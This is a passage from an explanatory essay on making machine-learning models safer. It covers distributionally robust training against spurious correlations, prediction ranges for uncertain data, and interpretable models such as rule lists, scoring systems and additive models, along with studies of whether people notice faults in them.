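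The researchers then penalised large parameter values far more heavily than usual, so that the networks could no longer fit every training example. Worst-group accuracy was now 37.8 per cent with ERM and 86.7 per cent with group DRO. When a network cannot avoid mistakes in training, the choice of objective determines which group those mistakes affect. A further refinement adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant the developer tunes. This gives more weight in training to small groups, where good training results are least likely to carry over to new cases.

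### Robust training against simple rebalancing

Group DRO has a much simpler rival. A developer can draw equally often from each group and otherwise train as usual. In the two-model example this also favours B, since with groups of equal size the average error is 16 per cent for A and 8 per cent for B. Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods on CelebA and two other datasets. In Waterbirds, they had pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appeared over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. In MultiNLI, a model has to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. Worst-group accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

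| Dataset | ERM | Rebalancing | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points. Rebalancing achieved most of group DRO's benefit on the two image datasets but failed on the text. Sagawa and colleagues show that for simple models with a convex loss, some fixed set of weights always reproduces the DRO solution. But finding those weights is as hard as solving the DRO problem, and for neural networks they may not exist.

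In 2023 Kirichenko and colleagues introduced Deep Feature Reweighting, which trains a network with ERM and then retrains only its last layer on a small dataset with groups of equal size. The idea is that the network has already learned the reliable features but gives them too little weight. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports that this gave results similar to group DRO in the original experiments, but that independent benchmarks have sometimes found plain ERM to be as good as the specialised methods. In tests reported in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025), retraining the last layer nearly matched group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (90.2 against 90.6 per cent) but fell well behind on CelebA (80.7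 against 89.3 per cent).

### When the shift lies outside the set

Group DRO assumes that the groups' shares of the data may change but the groups themselves stay the same. Jo and colleagues tested what happens when a small group changes too. They removed blond men with glasses from the CelebA training data, then tested the trained networks on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3 per cent on the original data to 59.8 per cent. A similar change to Waterbirds, in which the waterbirds on land belonged to different species in training and testing, did much less harm. Accuracy was 91.7 per cent, compared with 94.1 per cent without the change (after the researchers had corrected some mislabelled birds).

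The solution is a larger set with two levels. The group shares can vary freely, and the distribution within each group can also move by a limited Wasserstein distance, which measures how far cases must be moved to turn one distribution into another. An f-divergence can only reweight examples already in the data, whereas a Wasserstein distance allows for cases nobody has collected. The permitted distance for a group of $n_g$ examples is $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, so it is largest for the smallest groups, whose few examples are the least reliable guide to the group as a whole.

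During training, the algorithm shifts the network's internal representation of an example within the permitted distance, in a direction that raises the loss, and then applies the group DRO steps to the altered version. This raised accuracy on the blond men with glasses from 59.8 to 72.1 per cent and lowered average accuracy by about one point. However, the same method scored 90.4 per cent on the original data, so most of the drop in accuracy caused by the glasses remained.

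Small groups are also the weak point in Delzer and Bender's study, which ran several correction methods on nine tests based on five image datasets. In eight of the tests, each minority group had only 8 training images and 2 validation images for choosing settings. One task was to recognise breast cancer in tissue images whose colour revealed the hospital, which was correlated with the diagnosis. Delzer and Bender first trained a network with ERM on each dataset and then tried to correct it. They measured accuracy in each of four groups and averaged the four results.

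Group DRO scored higher than ERM in all nine tests, raising the mean from 64.7 to 71.3 per cent. The gain was largest on one version of the cancer data, from 55.3 to 72.6 per cent, and almost zero on one version of the blond hair task, from 72.7 to 73.0 per cent. Retraining the last layer on balanced data gave a lower mean, 68.8 per cent, but beat group DRO in four of the nine tests.

These conditions put group DRO at a disadvantage. Most of the networks it had to correct already fitted their training data perfectly, which left little loss for it to act on, and two validation images per group are too few to choose settings reliably. A method called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation did much better, with a mean of 84.1 per cent. It edits images until the network changes its answer, uses a teacher to check whether the correct answer has changed too, and adds the images where it has not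 to the training data. The teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a second network trained on balanced data, and group DRO had no such help. Bender also helped develop Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation.

Developers rarely have group labels, so Delzer and Bender tried to produce them with a tool that clusters images by which parts influenced the network. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine tests. On the other version of the cancer data, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 75.6 per cent with the true labels but 38.6 per cent with the automatic ones, below the uncorrected network's 42.1 per cent. The developer therefore has to know which pattern is suspect and which examples contain it.

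Some recent methods for language models avoid fixed labels. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups problems by how often the model currently solves them, so the groups change as it learns. *TPO* (2026), which covers training models to match people's preferences, keeps the groups but guards against changes in prompts and preferences as well as group shares. Difficulty is easy to measure automatically, but a group of hard problems may be unrelated to a pattern that will fail in use.

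### When the records themselves are uncertain

A second family of methods deals with wrong labels and missing values, where the developer may know only the range that contains the true value. These methods analyze what a model would predict if it were trained on each dataset compatible with what the developer knows.

Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Uncertain Data*, call these the possible datasets $D_1, D_2, \ldots$ Training on each gives a possible model $f_i$, and the prediction range for a new case $x$ runs from the lowest to the highest prediction that any of the models makes:

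$$V(x)=\Big[\inf_i f_i(x),\;\sup_i f_i(x)\Big]$$

Suppose a model's prediction is the average of four past values. Three of them are 2, 4 and 6, and the fourth is missing but lies between 0 and 8. The prediction is then between 3 and 5.

With many uncertain values, there are far too many possible datasets to train on one by one. Zhu and colleagues' system, Zorro, handles them all at once for linear regression. It represents an age between 40 and 60 as $50+10\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ can be anything from −1 to 1, and carries the symbol through the training calculation. This keeps track of which quantities depend on the same unknown. If only the interval were stored, subtracting the age from itself would give a range from −20 to 20 instead of zero. Some steps still need approximation, but any error this introduces makes the range wider, so the range Zorro reports always contains the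 true one.

The researchers tested Zorro on the fuel consumption of 392 cars and the medical insurance charges of 1,338 people, after adding artificial uncertainty to the training data. They called a prediction robust if its range was narrow enough, for instance less than 5 per cent of the spread of fuel consumption. When the labels were highly uncertain, an earlier method based on intervals could not certify most predictions as robust, while Zorro certified all of them. Fewer predictions were robust when a feature, the weight of the car, was uncertain. In another test, the researchers estimated the effect of a treatment from data with missing values. Filling the gaps with values from similar records, a common practice, sometimes gave an effect in the wrong direction. Zorro's range was guaranteed to contain the true estimate.

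Zorro works only for linear models, and Zhu and colleagues expect other types to be difficult. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023), which dealt with label errors in linear models, describes an exact solution as impractical even for decision trees. Zorro also doesn't address spurious correlations. Even if the Mount Sinai and NIH records had been perfectly accurate, leaving one possible dataset and a prediction range of zero width, the network would still have learned to recognise the hospital. The range is most useful for deciding when to consult a person, because a wide range shows that the prediction depends on unknown facts.

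Some work connects the two families. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) takes labels that come from rough automatic rules, puts upper and lower bounds on the probability of each label, and makes the predictions that minimise the worst-case expected loss. Cao and Li (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, allow for arbitrary errors in the labels and for changes in the group shares at the same time. They prove that their algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best possible worst-case loss, but only for a single neuron.

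### A safety reserve or an inherently safe design?

DRO has the aim that Varshney and Alemzadeh set for inherently safe design, yet they class such training as a safety reserve. They give two formulas, modelled on the engineer's safety factor, which is a ratio of loads, and safety margin, which is a difference. Let $\theta$ stand for what the developer does not know about the data, such as the share of the smaller group. $R(h,\theta)$ is the risk of model $h$ for a given $\theta$, and $R^*(\theta)$ is the lowest risk that any model could have achieved if the developer had known $\theta$. Training then limits or minimises one of these quantities:

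$$\max_\theta\frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max_\theta\big(R(h,\theta)-R^*(\theta)\big)$$

Both formulas compare a model with the best one available, whereas DRO uses only the loss. When one group is hard for every model, DRO may therefore reduce accuracy a lot on other groups for a tiny gain on that one. The two formulas count only the errors that a better choice of model would have avoided.

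The two formulas can also rank models differently. If models A and B from the earlier example are the only candidates, A's error is at worst 20 percentage points above the better model's (30 per cent against 10), and B's is at worst 4 points above (6 per cent against 2), so B is better by the difference. The two tie by the ratio, because in both cases the error is three times the better model's. For a medical diagnosis the difference seems the better guide, since it reflects how many more patients get a wrong answer.

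Neither formula refers to a particular pattern in the model, so a model can satisfy either and still rely on the doubtful pattern. In one of Delzer and Bender's tests, on artificial images in which background brightness was the spurious feature, a model trained with group DRO still misclassified about half of the minority images. By the engineering definition, these methods control the hazard but do not exclude it.

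Yet robust training can lead a model to exclude an uncertain feature altogether. Suppose that a bird's shape alone identifies it with 20 per cent errors, and that the background matches the bird in anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent of cases but is otherwise unrelated to the shape. Any use of the background that prevents mistakes when it always matches will cause at least as many when it never does. The model with the lowest worst-case error therefore ignores the background. The argument for causal variables uses similar reasoning. However, this is the ideal solution for known distributions, and a network whose training data include only 56 waterbirds on land can at best approximate it.

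So it makes more sense to classify the trained model than the training method. If changing the background behind a bird never changes the model's prediction, the developer has excluded that hazard, whether through DRO or another method. If the prediction sometimes changes, the model has at best a safety reserve.

The distinction affects how much the developer has to foresee. A reserve protects only against the shifts in the chosen set, as the example of blond men with glasses showed, so someone has to keep checking that conditions are still within that set. A model that ignores the background needs no such check for changes in background, even ones nobody foresaw.

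Safety reserves are more useful when the developer has nothing to exclude, as with the label errors and changes in class frequency that Varshney and Alemzadeh mention. Pneumonia, for example, will be more common in some hospitals than in others however the developer designs the model, so training can at best keep errors tolerable across the plausible range of frequencies.

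## Interpretable models and how a faulty rule is found and removed

Group DRO works only if a developer already suspects a particular pattern and knows which training examples contain it. With an interpretable model, the developer can look for suspicious patterns in the model's rule without having one in mind beforehand.

### What counts as interpretable

Here, a model is interpretable if the rule people read is the rule that produces the predictions. A post hoc explanation does not meet this definition, because it usually comes from a second, simpler model fitted to the outputs of the first. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the original model would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the black box. For example, an explanation that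 matches the original model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent.

A simple model can closely match a complex model's predictions and still misdescribe how the complex model works. Courts in the United States use a commercial system called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race mattered in the linear model, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can closely match the predictions of one that uses only those two. If COMPAS doesn't use race, an engineer can't repair it by removing race from its inputs.

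Because of this gap between explanation and model, Varshney and Alemzadeh don't count repairing an opaque model after training as inherently safe design.

Publishing a model's code is not enough to reveal a faulty rule, because the model's behaviour depends on its data as much as on its software. Someone who read all the code behind a chest X-ray network would learn nothing about metal tokens or portable scanners. Secrecy is a separate obstacle. Rudin thinks people could easily read COMPAS if the company released it, whereas a large neural network is unreadable even when all its parameters are public.

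A simple type of model is not always one that people can read. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complains that researchers use the word "interpretable" without an agreed meaning, and separates three kinds of transparency: a person may be able to work through the whole calculation, understand each part of it, or prove something about the training procedure, such as that it always reaches the same solution. A rule list can be too long to follow, and a linear model's inputs can be so heavily processed that people can't interpret its weights. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a very large decision tree.

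This is a good reason to state a definition, as Lipton also asks, but not to give up on the idea. To remove a hazard, people mainly need to understand what each part of the model does before taking any part out, and a proof that training converges doesn't help with that.

### Rule lists and rule sets

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a computer checks in order, stopping at the first match. Rudin gives an example trained on records from Broward County, Florida, which predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

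1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 30-year-old with three prior offences reaches the last line, so the list predicts no arrest. On the county's data, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Long forms are also more likely to contain errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

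An algorithm called CORELS produced the list by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f\text{ misclassifies example }i]+\lambda\times\text{size}(f)$$

where the size is the number of rules and $\lambda$ is the price of each rule. With 1,000 training examples and $\lambda=0.01$, an extra rule has to prevent at least ten mistakes to earn its place. There are far too many possible lists to check one by one, but CORELS uses theorems to discard most of them unseen, and found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

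A rule set has no order, and in its simplest form it predicts "yes" if any of its rules matches, so a reader can judge each rule alone. In a rule list, a rule's meaning depends on the rules above it, and deleting a rule passes its cases to the rules below. If a court struck out rule 1, rule 3 would still predict arrest for a 19-year-old man with five prior offences.

### Scoring systems

A scoring system is a linear model with a few small whole-number weights, which a person can add up by hand. Doctors have written hundreds of them. Rudin's example, which an algorithm produced from data, predicts arrest within three years of release from prison:

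| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| At least 2 prior arrests | +1 |
| Prior arrests at or above a second, higher cut-off | +1 |
| Prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, one of them under a local ordinance, scores 3 and has a predicted risk of 88.1 per cent. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 1 and has a predicted risk of 50 per cent. The predicted risk is $1/(1+e^{-(s-1)})$, where $s$ is the score, so each point multiplies the predicted odds of arrest by about 2.7.

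The algorithm, RiskSLIM, looks for whole-number weights between −10 and 10 that minimise the logistic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, plus $\lambda$ for each nonzero weight. This is hard to do by hand, and one of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, dropping and rounding variables before using RiskSLIM. A developer can remove a suspect feature from the finished system by crossing out its row.

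### Additive models

A generalised additive model replaces the points with a curve for each feature. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), uses a version that also allows for pairs of features:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, the function $g$ is the log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. A reader can plot each $f_j$ as a curve that shows how much feature $j$ adds to the log odds at each of its values. The pairwise terms $f_{ij}$ capture effects that depend on two features at once, and each can be plotted as a heat map.

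In a model of deaths from pneumonia, for example, a baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10 per cent. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, which raises the risk to 14 per cent if nothing else is unusual. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least another 1, which raises the risk to about 30 per cent.

A popular way to learn the curves is the Explainable Boosting Machine, which works as follows:

1. Divide the range of each feature into bins, and start from the constant prediction that gives the lowest loss.
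2. Fit a small decision tree to the remaining errors, using only the first feature, and add a small fraction of its output to the prediction.
3. Do the same with the second feature, then the third, and so on. After the last feature, start again from the first, and repeat this many times.
4. Add together all the trees that used the same feature. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), which applies the method to ground that slides sideways, notes that the sum is a single curve because each tree depends on one feature only.
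5. Rank the pairs of features by how much of the remaining error they explain, and add the best few.

Taking the features in turn, in small steps, matters when they are correlated. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) explains that ordinary boosting considers all the features at once, while taking them one at a time limits the effects of correlation. The procedure then shifts each curve to average zero over the training data, so an engineer can delete a curve without changing the average score.

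An engineer can also redraw part of a curve. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program for doing this. The user selects a stretch of the curve and can set it to zero, level it with its neighbours, replace it with a straight line or force it to rise steadily. To make it rise, the program finds the closest curve that never falls, giving more weight to bins with more patients. It recalculates accuracy after every change and keeps a log.

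A doctor used the program on a model that predicted which children at a hospital needed treatment for sepsis. The predicted risk dipped for body temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The doctor saw no good medical reason for a child to be safer at those temperatures, suspected that the dip reflected delays in treatment, and levelled it. Outside medicine, *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes how engineers changed two of the three main curves in a model that detects the tops of severe storms in satellite images.

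### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another program in the study produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

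The rule fit the data. Patients with asthma who caught pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Using the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent some patients with asthma home without that care. The model itself would then have caused a concept shift, which is a form of distribution shift.

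The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma feature, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody could see. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received more aggressive treatment. So the researchers used logistic regression, in which they could change the weight on asthma by hand.

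Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets two decades later. It recorded 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 10.86 per cent of whom had died. They trained several kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
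| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The last model had 56 terms, one for each feature and ten for pairs of features. It too gave patients with asthma a lower risk, but this time the pattern was visible on a graph. Caruana and colleagues write that an engineer can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero, or by using medical knowledge to redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk. The graphs also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care.

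The table cannot show whether the repair made the model safer. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so the asthma rule would have made the predictions for them more accurate. Caruana and colleagues report no results for a repaired model. Setting the term to zero is only a partial repair, because it gives patients with asthma an average risk, while their risk without hospital care is much higher. The right risk cannot be estimated from the data because so few of these patients went without intensive care.

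Whether the rule is a fault depends on what the model is used for. In a set of slides, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the care that patients actually receive. The model needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

### The resignation rules

In IBM's project to predict resignations, employees who had resigned were the positive training examples and current employees were the negative ones. Some negative labels were bound to be wrong, because some current employees were about to leave.

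By reading the rules, the team learned that employees of an acquired company had signed contracts to stay for a fixed period. Suppose one rule predicted that anyone from the acquired company would stay. It would do well on the historical data and on new data until the contracts ran out. Then it could fail to predict departures among employees who had just become free to leave.

The asthma rule contradicts what doctors know, so any doctor would question it. A rule based on the contracts makes sense, and only someone who knows that the contracts expire would see the problem. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe the case in a few sentences and give no accuracy figures with or without the rules.

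### Rudin's case for requiring readable models

Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend interpretable models, but Rudin wants governments to consider requiring them. One proposed rule would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, describes this rule as requiring whoever deploys a black box to show that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. A milder rule would require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem.

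Such rules would achieve little if accurate interpretable models were rare. Rudin expects them to be common because of the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best. When the data allow many different models in this set, at least one is likely to be simple enough to read. Rudin presents this argument as a conjecture, and it doesn't guarantee a readable model for any particular problem. D'Amour and colleagues consider it dangerous to have so many similarly accurate models, because ordinary tests cannot distinguish the reliable ones from the rest.

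Interpreting a model can also expose faults in the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some dating from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Interpreting the results led to larger gains by revealing errors in the data and false assumptions about how people had produced it.

Lipton warns against giving up predictive power too readily. Insisting on transparent models may win doctors' trust in the short term but get in the way of better health care later. The pneumonia project faced this choice when it turned down its most accurate models. How often the choice arises is an empirical matter, but even a readable model that matches the black box is safer only if four further claims hold:

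1. The fault is visible in the rule.
2. People who read the rule notice the fault.
3. They can tell a fault from a fact.
4. Removing the fault doesn't move it to a correlated feature.

The second and third are claims about people, which experiments with human readers can test. The other two depend on the models.

### Whether the fault is visible

A readable model allows a search that is impractical for most opaque ones. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, a paper that Varshney co-wrote, compare a new model $f$ with a trusted reference model $f_0$, such as a scoring system that doctors have used for decades. They look for the case on which the two disagree most:

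$$\max_{x\in\mathcal{C}}D(f(x),f_0(x))$$

Here $D$ measures the disagreement, and $\mathcal{C}$ contains every case the model could receive, however improbable. For two decision trees, the result can be computed exactly because each tree gives the same prediction for all cases that reach the same end point, or leaf. A tree with 20 leaves and a reference tree with 10 require at most 200 comparisons.

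An additive model without pairwise terms is also easy to search. If the reference is a constant and the features can vary independently, the highest prediction is found by taking the highest point on each feature's curve. With 46 features of 100 bins each, this requires checking 4,600 values instead of $100^{46}$ combinations.

Wei and colleagues stress that a large disagreement is only a reason to investigate, since the new model may have found something useful. The search is also better at finding extreme predictions than small errors. The asthma term shifted the score modestly, so comparing the model with a constant would probably have turned up fevers and blood tests instead. Comparing it with a scoring system in which asthma raises the risk would have been more likely to expose the asthma term.

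The greater difficulty is that equally accurate readable models can look very different. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), Chang, Tan and colleagues trained additive models on records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County. The standard boosting method, which takes the features in turn, produced a clear effect of race. A variant that always picked the most informative feature next produced almost none, although its overall loss was only 0.5 per cent higher. Chang and colleagues think the variant absorbed the racial pattern through stronger features correlated with race. A reader who checked the variant's race curve would wrongly conclude that the model was free of the pattern.

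The type of curve also affects how easily a reader can spot a fault. In an intensive care dataset, staff had often not measured how well the healthier patients absorbed oxygen, and someone had filled the gaps with the average value, 332. Boosted trees showed a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332, an obvious clue. Splines, which are smooth curves, could not follow the drop. They spread it over values from 300 to 600 and underestimated the risk of patients in that range, with nothing on the graph to alert a reader.

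Pairwise terms can also hide part of a feature's effect. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) points out that part of the effect can move between the feature's own curve and its pairwise terms without changing any prediction. Part of an asthma effect could therefore sit in a heat map of asthma and age, and remain there after an engineer sets the asthma curve to zero. A procedure called purification prevents this by specifying how the model divides the effect.

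Reading one model doesn't reveal what another has learned. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, explains that the rule program of the 1990s never produced rules about chest pain or heart disease. Researchers noticed those patterns only in the later additive model, and now believe that the neural networks had learned them too. This supports the decision not to use the networks, because correcting them for asthma alone would have left the other patterns in place.

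So the visibility claim is true in a limited sense. The curves and pairwise terms of an additive model fully account for its predictions. But a fault may appear under the name of another feature, or be spread across terms so that its effect in each is too small to notice. Faults are also harder to find in a large model. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms, and explained its predictions for three patients instead of examining every graph.

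### Whether removal moves the fault

An engineer who finds a faulty feature can edit the finished model or retrain it without the feature. The two can have very different results. Caruana and colleagues warn that retraining without a feature changes the curves of correlated features.

In a simplified version of the pneumonia model, asthma lowers the score by 0.6 and wheezing, another of the 46 features, has no effect. If half the patients who wheeze have asthma, compared with 5 per cent of the others, the asthma term lowers the score by an average of 0.30 among patients who wheeze and 0.03 among the rest. If a developer deletes the asthma feature and retrains a linear model of the score, the new model will give wheezing a weight equal to the difference, about −0.27. Patients who wheeze for other reasons will then look safer than they are. If the developer instead sets the asthma term to zero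 and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, wheezing still has no effect.

Editing is therefore the better method, but Wang and colleagues interviewed seven data scientists who used additive models at work, and most said they dealt with odd patterns by changing the features instead. One had removed features whose curves looked wrong. An engineer who edits a model also has to leave the edit in place, because retraining on new data with the same flaw would bring the pattern back.

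Editing one term fails to remove a faulty rule when training has already divided the rule's effect among several features. If asthma had a term of −0.4 and wheezing −0.2, for example, setting the asthma term to zero would leave a third of the fault in the model. The Explainable Boosting Machine makes this more likely because it trains on the features in turn. Training this way also made the effect of race visible in the Broward County models, so it can help people see a pattern but leave them with more curves to correct.

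There is little direct evidence on how much of a pattern moves to other features when one feature is removed. Chang and colleagues removed race from the standard boosted model of the Broward County data and retrained it. The overall loss rose by only 0.1 per cent, which could mean that other features had replaced race or that race had contributed little. The loss for Asian defendants rose by 6 per cent, but there were only 31 of them. Chang and colleagues did not measure how the curves for the other features changed.

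Lipton's objection to reading too much into weights also applies here. In a linear model, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. People at high risk may be more likely to get vaccinated, so a model without those features can associate vaccination with a higher risk of flu. A weight or curve describes an association given the other features in the model, and deleting one feature can reverse the direction of another's association.

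GAM Changer helps somewhat with this. When a user selects part of a curve, the program shows which other features are unusually common or rare among the affected patients. In the pneumonia model, the predicted risk fell sharply after the age of 100, and the researchers raised it to match that of slightly younger patients. The program showed that the edit mainly affected women. A similar check on asthma could point an engineer to wheezing or chronic lung disease, whose curves would also need checking. The program can't reveal an influence that nobody recorded, such as a doctor's decision to treat some patients sooner.

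## Whether people find the faults and what readability costs in accuracy

A readable rule makes a model safer only if someone who reads it notices what is wrong. Researchers have studied whether people notice faults when they check a single prediction before acting on it, as a doctor might, and when they audit the whole model before anyone uses it, as the IBM team did with its resignation rules. Inherently safe design depends on the audit, because overruling one bad prediction leaves the faulty rule in place.

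### Lay people checking single predictions

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

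The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it far overpriced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment that the researchers had invented as a test. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price than those who saw a black box (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result, but the effect was small in both. The test statistics imply that seeing the weights accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in how far people departed from the model in the first experiment, and about 3 per cent in the second.

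People who saw the weights of the two-feature model understood it well enough to guess its predictions more accurately, but they were no better at correcting its mistakes. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model estimated the sale price more accurately than people with one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

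A model's format also affects how people use it. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people the same model either as a set of rules or as a scoring function. People relied more on the scoring function and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers replaced its whole-number weights with fractions, people behaved much as they did with the rules. Whole-number weights make a scoring system easy to use, but they may also make people less careful.

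In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result. They trained an Explainable Boosting Machine to predict bicycle rentals from deliberately too little data, so its curves contained errors such as higher demand in strong winds. They told 42 people with decision-making jobs that the model was imperfect, and let them study the curves and practise with feedback. On new cases, the participants' predictions were off by 99 bicycles on average, compared with 121 for the model.

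The participants also had to choose, from six options, the part of a curve where the model was most wrong. They knew that there were faults to find, but they chose correctly only 33 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. Every participant saw the curves, so their better predictions could have come from the feedback or from ordinary knowledge about cycling.

Prose explanations can mislead lay people more than a prediction alone does. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in Nature Medicine in which people diagnosed skin lesions with the help of AI. When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 21.1 per cent if a language model explained the answer and by 14.6 per cent if they saw only the answer. Primary care physicians were harder to mislead, and with the explanations their confidence better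 matched whether they were right. These explanations were post hoc, so the study provides little evidence about readable models, but it suggests that knowing the subject protects people from persuasive mistakes.

### Data scientists auditing a whole model

The people who build a model are best placed to remove a faulty rule from it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used an Explainable Boosting Machine, and five used boosted trees with SHAP, a post hoc method that divides each prediction into contributions from the features. The researchers built six common problems into the task, asked a question about each, and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

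| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average, 38, for some high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Data from 1994, which may not describe incomes today | 10 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two features containing the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Too few misclassified cases to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

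The data scientists noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, yet they rated their understanding of the graphs at 5.6 out of 7. The false ages made the predicted chance of a high income jump at 38, which is the kind of clue an additive model is supposed to reveal. One participant saw on the additive model's graph that 38 had the strongest positive effect and, without knowing why, decided that it made sense. The result is disappointing for additive models, and one of the paper's co-authors, Caruana, did much to promote them.

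Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Those who used the additive model read its graphs more accurately than the others read SHAP's graphs. For about half the participants, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, especially if they were using the additive one. But few people in any group voiced suspicion, and the rearrangement made no significant difference to how ready they thought the model was for use. About two thirds of all participants rated it as ready.

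Experience does not reliably help people find faults. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The novices tended to treat SHAP's output as the truth, while the experts distrusted it and often ignored it. Some of the output showed signs that unusual data points had biased the model. Several experts blamed SHAP for these signs, and only two recognised that the fault lay in the data and the model.

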